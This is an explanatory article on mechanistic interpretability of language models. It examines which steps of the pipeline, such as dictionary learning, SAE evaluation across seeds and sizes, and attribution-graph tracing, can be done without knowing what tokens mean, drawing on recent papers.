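# Structure and meaning in language model interpretability: which steps need knowledge of human concepts

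## Which steps make up an interpretability pipeline, and how can we tell whether one needs meaning?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers look at the numbers inside the network, change some of them, and measure how the output changes. With language models, the networks behind chatbots, they usually split the model's internal activity into parts, trace how the parts affect one another, name them, and judge which ones matter. Some of this work is arithmetic, and the rest requires someone who understands what the text is about.

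The division matters in practice because labeling the parts is slow and error-prone. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports numerous labeling mistakes even when the model was only adding two-digit numbers. It also matters because some people have proposed AI systems that know about science but not about people. Such a system could help interpret other models only with steps that need no knowledge of human concepts.

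### Tokens, layers and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A separate program splits the text into tokens and replaces each with an integer, its position in a fixed vocabulary. The model receives only these integers, which don't encode that "dog" is closer in meaning to "puppy" than to "carburetor". If the model treats "dog" and "puppy" alike, that similarity comes from training.

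The model first turns each integer into a list of numbers and then passes the lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write what happens at layer $k$ as two additions:

$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k)$$

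Here $H$ holds one column of numbers per token. $\mathrm{Attn}$ is attention, the part of the layer that moves information between tokens. $\mathrm{MLP}$ is the multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer, which transforms each token's column separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Because the layers only add to this total, its final value is the sum of the contributions from every earlier component, and researchers can ask how large each contribution is. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) traces several standard methods to this property.

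At the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains.

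The obvious candidates for the "parts" of such a model are its neurons, the individual units of an MLP. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a neuron that would be easy to interpret. Its value is large whenever the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and turning it up or down moves the output toward or away from blue-related words. Real neurons often respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a person, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The survey's definition also requires that changing the neuron affect the model's behavior on each of the unrelated concepts, so responding to them is not enough.

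A common explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons, which works fairly well as long as few concepts are active at once. If this is right, individual neurons are the wrong unit of analysis.

Dictionary learning is the leading attempt to find a better unit. It learns a large set of features such that each activation is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. A feature is one direction or unit in this decomposition and is active on few tokens; some papers call it a latent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does dictionary learning by rebuilding an activation from a few active features. A transcoder is similar, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. A cross-layer transcoder also writes to all later layers.

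### From parts to a tested explanation

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into decomposition, description and validation, and notes that the same division fits an engine or software. Decomposition breaks the network into simpler parts. Description produces hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact. Validation tests these hypotheses, for instance by predicting when a part will be active or what switching it off will change. When a test fails, researchers revise the description or the decomposition.

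Ameisen and colleagues count four steps because they treat the interactions between components as a separate step. In one of their examples, which shows all four steps, the model receives the name of a fictional organization, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and completes the acronym with "DAG".

For the decomposition, the team trained a cross-layer transcoder and substituted it for the model's MLP layers, producing a replacement model whose computation runs through features. For the interactions, they built an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its edges show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. For the descriptions, they studied texts on which each feature was active and gave it a short label, such as "say DAG". They also grouped features that play the same role into supernodes. For the validation,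 they returned to the original model, pushed a supernode's features to the negative of their normal values, and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" supernode affected the supernode that promotes "DA". Other researchers often use ablation for this step, setting a component's activation to zero or to a reference value and measuring how the output changes.

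Sharkey and colleagues include the interactions in the description step, which is fine for many purposes. Separating them is useful here because a computer can work out the attribution graph before anyone has described a single feature. The graph can even help people label the features. Features in the middle layers tend to be abstract and hard to name, and Ameisen and colleagues used each one's connections in the graph as a clue to what it was.

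### Starting from the parts or from the concept

This pipeline identifies the model's parts first and their roles afterwards. Sharkey and colleagues call this approach reverse engineering and contrast it with concept-based interpretability, where a researcher starts with a human concept and looks for it in the model.

The usual tool for the concept-based approach is a probe. A researcher picks a concept, such as positive sentiment, collects example texts, and labels each one as positive or not. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the model's activations. If the classifier is linear, it gives a direction in activation space that correlates with the concept. This procedure requires human understanding before anyone examines the activations, so a probe can find only concepts that someone thought to look for and could define well enough to label examples.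 Because a probe detects correlations, it may also find information that the model never uses.

Human concepts can enter even earlier, when a model is designed. Barez and colleagues discuss concept bottleneck models, whose designers force the computation to pass through a list of human concepts fixed in advance. They call this a semantic constraint and contrast it with structural constraints such as sparsity and modularity, which limit the form of the computation but not what it is about.

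Working from the parts is attractive mainly because a model may do things in ways nobody would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer (the standard architecture for language models) that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. People would do this by carrying digits, but the model had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Barez and colleagues allow for this possibility by defining a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have any natural description in human terms. A human concept is then a unit that people recognize and can name.

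So reverse engineering at least delays the need for someone to supply human concepts. How long it can delay this depends on the individual steps.

### Replacing the words with codes

Suppose someone replaces the text of every token with its own arbitrary code, so that "dog" becomes K-4471 wherever it occurs and "the" becomes Q-0093. The model is unchanged and receives the same integers as before. Only the strings shown to a person or a labeling program change.

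A step is structural if its result would be the same after this replacement, and semantic if it needs a person or program that understands what the tokens mean.

The code replacement requires less of the model than a similar idea in *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023). A lexinvariant model assigns a text the same probability after any permutation $\pi$ of the vocabulary: $p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = p(\pi(x_1),\dots,\pi(x_n))$. With a vocabulary of just a and b, it has to treat "aab" and "bba" as equally likely. An ordinary language model does not have this property. The code replacement does not require it, since nobody feeds the model a permuted text.

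Computing an edge in an attribution graph passes the test. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source feature is on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight that adds up every linear path from the vectors through which $s$ writes to the vector through which $t$ reads. All the ingredients are numbers that come out of the model and the transcoder. Put codes in place of the words, and every edge keeps its value to the last decimal.

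Writing a label fails this test. In the same project, a researcher who wanted to label a feature would open a page of text snippets on which the feature fires, with the strength of the firing highlighted at each token, and a list of the output tokens that the feature promotes. After the replacement, the snippets and the list would contain only codes. The researcher could still report that the feature fires on K-4471 when Q-0093 comes just before it, which would be true and might be useful, but wouldn't tell anyone that the feature has to do with dogs. Automated interpretation, in which a language model writes and scores the labels, has the same problem unless the model works out what the codes stand for, so automating the step doesn't remove the need for meaning.

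Labels based on reading the words can also be wrong. In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues mislabeled a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They thought it was about sums ending in 5, because of what came after the points where it responded in their text examples.

Some steps fit neither definition. In the acronym example, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, and the team grouped them because the only relevant fact about the word in this prompt is that it begins with D. Codes would hide the first letter, so a step that relied on it would fail the test, even though a simple program can check first letters without understanding the text. A step that passes therefore needs no understanding of the text, but failing shows only that a step uses the text somehow, so we still have to check what it uses.

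### Where human concepts can sit

Replacing the words with codes hides them from the reader, but it does not remove any human concepts in the training text or the researcher's choices.

People wrote the model's training text, mostly about things people care about, and researchers train the features on similar text. Replacing words with codes leaves the patterns of use intact. If "doctor" often appears near "hospital", the code for one often appears near the code for the other. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports an experiment that changed the training text itself, not just the display. Researchers replaced every content word in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with an invented one, but kept the word frequencies, co-occurrences and sentence frames. They trained language models on the result and measured how closely the models' activations aligned with recordings of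 human brain activity. Over three training runs, the score was 0.115 with the invented words and 0.107 with the original ones. The models therefore kept substantial alignment with the brain data without the familiar words, although the researchers caution that a comparable score does not prove equivalence, and the text still had the frame of English grammar.

The choice of training text also affects which features an SAE learns, without anyone having to name a feature. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding by Kissane and colleagues that SAEs trained on general pretraining text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format have one.

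A researcher's choices can also depend on human concepts. Ameisen and colleagues picked the acronym prompt because they knew what an acronym is. Sharkey and colleagues argue that circuit discovery, the search for the subset of components that carries out a given task, begins with a concept-based step because people define the task, even when the rest of the procedure is mechanical. Researchers also make choices about the decomposition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers get coarser or finer features depending on how they set up the SAE, and have no principled basis for preferring one result to another. They doubt that a single true decomposition exists, and would judge each one by how well it serves a given purpose. If they are right, better engineering will not remove the need for people to choose, though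 the purpose need not involve human concepts. For example, someone could choose a dictionary size purely to lower reconstruction error.

The reader is the person or program that turns a page of examples into a label, and the only one of the three that cannot do the job with the codes. Sharkey and colleagues warn that people who interpret a component from the examples that activate it most strongly may project their own understanding onto a model that is using unfamiliar concepts.

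These locations are easy to confuse, which usually leads people to treat "needs no human to read it" as if it meant "contains nothing about humans". Williams and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that does the representing, such as a direction in activation space. The content is what it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Interpretability papers use "feature" for both. Structural steps operate on vehicles and can do so without anyone knowing the content, but the vehicles still have content.

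In another prompt from *Circuit Tracing*, the model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays. A path in the attribution graph runs from features for Jordan and other celebrities, through features related to basketball, to the word "basketball". A computer can calculate every edge on that path even if the words are replaced by codes. The graph would still be about a famous athlete, and anyone who later obtained the code table could read it that way. Restricting the analysis to structural steps would not remove information about people from the features, so someone who wanted features without it would have to start with the training text.

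## Can features be found without knowing what they mean?

Features can be found without knowing what they mean, in the sense that training an SAE or a transcoder fits numbers to other numbers and never uses the text behind them. The resulting features depend on the dictionary size and level of sparsity that researchers choose, and even when those stay the same, different random starting points give partly different features. Some ways of choosing between the resulting sets of features use only numbers, while others test for concepts that people already have.

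### What an SAE computes

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, which give the strength of each feature. The decoder turns this list back into an approximation of the activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following form for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic:

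$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $F$ is the number of features, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of feature $i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is off unless its weighted sum is positive. The encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ determines what feature $i$ responds to, and the decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The constants $b_i$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are called biases. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to lower the loss:

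$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\|\, f_i(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets its weight $\lambda$. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of the feature's decoder vector. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the vectors, without changing the reconstruction.

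Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary has three features with unit-length directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The third feature alone, at strength 2, rebuilds the activation exactly, and so do the first two together, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. Both options have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is $2\lambda$ for the single feature and $2.8\lambda$ for the pair. The single feature therefore has the lower loss, and we can calculate this without knowing what any of the three directions stands for.

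The penalty has a side effect. With only the third feature active at strength $s$, the loss is $(2-s)^2 + \lambda s$, which is lowest at $s = 2 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the feature ends up at 1.9 and the reconstruction falls short. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe this shrinkage as the motivation for newer designs, including two common ones:

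- **TopK** keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, but every activation gets the same number of features.
- **JumpReLU** gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta$. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it stay as they are: $\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta)$, where $H$ is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths.

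If the encoder vectors in the example equal the three directions and there is no bias, the encoder's raw values are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the 2.0, which gives an exact reconstruction. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.8 does the same. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −1.8 also turns off the first two features, but it reduces the third to 0.2.

A cross-layer transcoder has the same ingredients, except that it predicts what the MLPs add to the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues define it by

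$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\, \mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

where $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the prediction of the MLP's real output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$. The sum runs over all layers up to $\ell$ because features in earlier layers can write to later ones. The loss again combines an error with a penalty:

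$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \|\mathbf{w}^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|\, a^{\ell}_i\right)$$

The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty barely increases when an already strong feature gets stronger. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active features. The constant $c$ controls how quickly $\tanh$ levels off.

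Every quantity in these equations is an activation, a weight, or a setting such as $\lambda$. The text affects training only through the activations, which the model computes from token integers. If someone replaced the words with codes and repeated the training with the same data order and random seed, they would get the same features. Dictionary learning is therefore a structural step, even though the choice of texts affects its result.

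### Measuring the fit

Researchers can also measure how well a dictionary fits without knowing what its features mean. The two standard measures are the reconstruction error and the average number of active features per token (L0). For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained had 10 million features, a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and 88 active features per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, they used 30 million features, but the error was still 21.7%, with 235 active features per token.

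A stricter measure puts the reconstruction back into the model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*, a public collection of tests for SAEs, compute

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's usual next-token loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. A score of 1 means that the substitution did no harm. Ameisen and colleagues made a similar check by replacing all the MLPs in the 18-layer model at once. The result had the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts, after they had excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Both checks compare token integers, so they work equally well with codes in place of words.

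These figures are averages, and the fit can be much worse on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, the transcoder reconstructed almost nothing at the scrambled tokens. A good average also doesn't show that the model uses these features, since another dictionary might fit equally well.

### Different seeds, different features

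A random seed determines the SAE's starting weights. The seed has nothing to do with the language model, so if there were a single right dictionary, we would hope to get it from any seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) provided encouraging early evidence, reporting that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed, although it compared only two.

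In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) looked at individual features. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed.

Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one SAE might correspond to feature 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They paired the features once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

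Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger open model from Meta, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. They attribute this to the loss function having many separate low points where training can stop.

The overlap fell with a larger dictionary or more active features, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs with the original penalty than for TopK SAEs. That probably explains why earlier studies, which used small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, found more than 90% of features in common. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection that many papers use, started from the same seed. Overlap among those SAEs may therefore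 be partly an artifact of the shared seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the comparison with 96 seeds, using TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a match, meaning a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. These percentages aren't directly comparable to the earlier 42%, because this study used a different model and didn't compare encoder vectors.

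They also compared designs on the same layer:

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with the original penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible design also has the worst fit. Longer training made TopK features more stable only up to a point, and about 8% of them were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

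The unstable features matter less than one would expect from how many there are. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of them from the reconstruction and, separately, some stable features. Removing unstable features harmed the fit and the model's predictions much less, even when they removed four times as many to make up for how rarely these features are active.

The unstable features also aren't random, since those from one SAE together span nearly the same region of activation space as those from another. The SAEs seem to represent that region with different directions, much as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. To test the idea, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features, 80 of them pointing in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time,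 but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

This makes Paulo and Belrose's result less worrying for finding which regions of activation space a model uses, but the result is still a problem for naming individual features. Some features that appear in only one run have labels that score well, so a convincing label is not evidence that another run would find the same feature.

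### What changes with the size of the dictionary

Even if the seed made no difference, someone would still have to choose the number of features. Leask and colleagues asked whether an SAE of any size finds "canonical units", a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and also used two from Gemma Scope.

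Their first method, stitching, moves features between SAEs of different sizes. If adding a feature from a larger SAE lowers the smaller one's reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing the information in that feature. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the stitched version now counts it twice. Leask and colleagues found features of both kinds at each step up in size that they tested, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. For example, 657 of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest SAE had no close match in the smallest. One of these is active on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE reconstructs activations noticeably worse where that phrase occurs.

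The other method tests whether features in large SAEs break down further. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 features, on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 features. This meta-SAE used about four of its features to rebuild each vector. It split the vector of a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany, electricity, space, and words that start with a capital E. The meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the vectors, so the decomposition is far from complete, but it shows that many features in the larger SAE are combinations of simpler ones.

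This can happen in the earlier example if (1, 0) stands for "blue" and (0, 1) for "square". The third direction then stands for a blue square, and using it lowers the penalty because one active feature replaces two. Leask and colleagues describe the same effect with three colors and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every colored shape, but an SAE with room for nine can learn one for each combination and use a single feature at a time. The lower loss is not evidence that the language model represents "blue square" as a single concept.

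One problem is feature splitting, where one feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues describe a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Ameisen and colleagues encountered splitting when they collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and the features were more specific in larger transcoders.

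The second problem is feature absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because more specific features represent them instead. Karvonen and colleagues explain it with a feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". The first is redundant whenever the second is active, because "short" always starts with S. Suppose the two directions are at right angles and each is needed at strength 1. Two separate features then incur a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. If the "short" feature points in the combined direction instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. The "starts with S" feature then activates on most words that start with S, but not on "short" and perhaps a few others. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities except New York and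 Los Angeles.

A computer given only codes can identify the tokens on which a feature is active, but not whether the feature has a gap. For example, noticing that a feature for U.S. cities is not active on New York, when it should be, requires knowing that New York is a U.S. city.

### Why the loss can't choose the size and sparsity

The loss can't determine how many features to use, because a larger dictionary generally fits better. In a series of dictionaries from Leask and colleagues, the number of active features stayed around 40, while the mean squared error fell at every step, from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, and showed no natural stopping point.

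Losses at two values of the sparsity setting $\lambda$ can't be compared directly, because changing $\lambda$ changes the loss function. TopK replaces $\lambda$ with $k$, but someone still has to choose $k$.

In practice, researchers choose the number of features and how many are active by computing budget and convention. Templeton and colleagues say they have no gold standard for judging a dictionary's quality. They fixed $\lambda$ at 5 because low losses at that value tended to go with interpretable features, then worked out how best to divide a given computing budget between more features and longer training. The result doesn't show how many features the model has, and in their largest SAE, with 34 million features, about 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) picks, at each layer, the available SAE whose number of active features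 is closest to 100. That target is reasonable, but it would be hard to rule out 50 or 200 instead.

Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand. That task could be numerical, such as predicting the effect of an ablation.

### Choosing without concepts

One candidate criterion is description length, which comes from information theory. It favors the dictionary that allows the shortest complete message about the activations. The message must include which features are active and how strongly, the remaining error, and the dictionary itself.

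Unlike the ordinary loss, description length penalizes larger dictionaries. Identifying one feature takes 14 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 and 20 bits in a dictionary of 1,048,576. If the smaller dictionary uses 50 features per token, it needs about 700 bits to identify them, so the larger one must use only 35 to match it on this part of the message. Researchers still have to choose how precisely to record the strengths and the error, and different choices can favor different dictionary sizes. The dictionary that gives the shortest message may also have a single entry for "blue square" if blue squares are common in the text. A short description length shows that a dictionary is efficient, but the model might still compute with different units.

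Another criterion that needs no knowledge of human concepts is whether SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to start a new SAE. After brief further training, it fit about as well as an ordinary SAE. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the share of stable features collapsed, although many of the features still got good scores for their labels. Checking agreement across seeds can therefore reveal a failure that reading the features may miss.

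Reproducibility across seeds isn't enough to choose a dictionary, because small dictionaries agree more than large ones and the design with the most stable features had the worst fit. A composite feature such as "blue square" might also reappear with every seed, since the same incentive applies in every run. It would also be a mistake to infer shared features from similar behavior. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that SAEs can behave similarly without containing the same features. Researchers therefore have to measure fit and reproducibility separately.

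Among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost anything by chance. Statistical tests can give some protection against such findings. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs, which are artificial decoys. Each decoy matches a real feature's correlations with the other features but has no connection of its own to the outcome under study. A classifier then predicts the outcome from the real features and the decoys together. A useless feature is equally likely to contribute more or less to the prediction than its decoy, so the number of features that fall below their decoys by a wide margin gives an estimate of how many useless ones exceed theirs by the same margin.

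Enkhbayar applied this test to 4,096 sentences from movie reviews and the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia 70M. The outcome was whether a review was positive or negative. The test selected 129 features at a target false discovery rate of 10%, so on average no more than a tenth of the selected features should be false positives.

The calculation doesn't use the words in the reviews, but people had to read the reviews to label them, so this experiment relied on a human concept. A researcher could run the same test without human labels by using an outcome from the model instead, such as whether its next prediction is token number 4,471.

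Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the 383 rejected features as noise or spurious correlations. A feature for quotation marks may be unrelated to sentiment but still be important to the model. The guarantee also depends on how well the decoys match the real features. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which is a questionable match for feature strengths that are never negative and often exactly zero. At best, the test limits false claims that features are related to one chosen outcome.

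### Testing for concepts people already know

SAEBench includes several tests that start from human concepts. In one, researchers train a classifier on short biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so that it confuses profession with gender. They then switch off the SAE features most related to gender. If the SAE has separate features for the two concepts, the classifier should get better at telling professors from nurses in a balanced set. Another test transfers feature strengths from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

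The test for absorption uses first letters, because a program can check them exactly:

1. Train a linear probe to detect a token's first letter from the model's activations, and treat the probe's direction as the true one.
2. Find the SAE feature that best predicts the letter. Add further features as long as each one clearly improves the prediction, since the concept may have split.
3. Collect the tokens where the probe is right but the chosen features miss the letter.
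4. Check whether some other active feature on those tokens supplies a large part of the activation's component along the probe's direction. If so, count the case as absorption.

As with the acronym in the previous section, the program needs the spelling of the tokens but not their meaning. People contributed the idea that a model might represent first letters. *A is for Absorption* (2024), which introduced the method, found more absorption in wider or sparser SAEs.

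Karvonen and colleagues used SAEBench to compare more than 200 SAEs. Several designs that had improved reconstruction scored similarly on the benchmark. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of its eight measures. They contain nested dictionaries, the smallest of which must give a usable reconstruction without the others. This keeps general features in place while the larger dictionaries add detail. Yet Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Someone who judged the SAEs only by that trade-off would have passed over the design that best matched the human concepts in the tests.

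Training a Matryoshka SAE takes no more knowledge of human concepts than training any other SAE. The nesting is a structural constraint, and researchers needed human concepts only to find out that it helped. They can now apply it to a model whose text they can't read, if they assume that it helps there too.

The rankings can change because of training details. The first version of SAEBench found relatively little absorption in ReLU SAEs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, ReLU SAEs had more absorption than any other type tested. The researchers think the earlier ReLU SAEs showed little absorption because so many of their features were never active.

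These tests can show that a dictionary separates gender from profession, or that it has few gaps for first letters. Like probes, they cover only the concepts someone thought to include. If a model relies on a unit that has no human name, an SAE could represent it badly and still score well. The numerical criteria apply to named and unnamed units alike, but they don't measure whether a dictionary divides things up the way people do.

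### Starting from neurons instead

Researchers face all these choices because they train a new dictionary. The model's neurons are already a set of units and need no extra training. The usual objection to using neurons is superposition, meaning each concept may be spread over many of them.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this makes neurons a poor starting point for tracing circuits. The researchers used sentences in which Llama 3.1 8B has to match a verb to its subject, such as "The parents" followed by "are" or "is". For each type of unit, they ranked the units by estimated importance, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained, and the circuit is sparse if 200 units preserve nearly all of it.

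Circuits of about 200 neurons preserved nearly the whole preference and were about as sparse as circuits built from SAE features. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier work to two changes. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's outputs, which already mix the contributions of many neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating importance closed most of the remaining gap.

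This conflicts with Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. But the two groups made different comparisons. Ameisen and colleagues removed all neurons below a fixed activation level, which can discard weakly active neurons that matter. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues did not report the simpler comparison of running the same tracing method on neurons instead of transcoder features. Subject-verb agreement is also a narrow task, so the result doesn't show that neurons do as well on every task. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites further evidence of sparse computation in the neurons of a more recent model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

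Neurons have clear advantages over dictionary features for structural work. They require no choice of dictionary size and introduce no reconstruction error, and two researchers who study the same model always start with the same units, though retraining the model could produce different neurons. A dictionary also isn't necessarily more compact than the set of neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have 425,984 features in total, while the model has 239,616 MLP neurons.

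A sparse circuit can still be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then used an automated method to trace the answer to 257 neurons without using any descriptions of them. To explain what those neurons were doing, they read descriptions of them, selected 23 neurons whose descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted these into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

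## Can a circuit be traced and tested without reading it?

An attribution graph built from transcoder features can be traced and tested without descriptions of those features, as can the neuron circuit for the question about Dallas. A program can compute every edge, rank the nodes, discard most of them, and check the rest by running experiments on the model, all without interpreting the text. It is harder to determine how closely the graph matches the original model, and the graph leaves some things out.

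### Making the model linear for one prompt

An edge in an attribution graph states how much one feature contributes to another. For that to be well defined, contributions have to add up, and three operations in a language model prevent this:

- **MLPs** apply a nonlinear function to their neurons, so the effect of one input depends on the others.
- **Attention heads**, the separate units of an attention layer, give each earlier token a score and use the softmax to turn the scores into weights, called the attention pattern. They then move information between tokens in proportion to these weights, which themselves depend on the activations.
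- **Normalization** divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before a layer reads it, so a larger contribution from one feature shrinks all the others.

Ameisen and colleagues remove all three obstacles for a single prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and normalization denominators, and treat these as constants. They replace the MLPs with transcoder features. Wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the MLP's real output, they add the difference back as another constant. They call the result a local replacement model.

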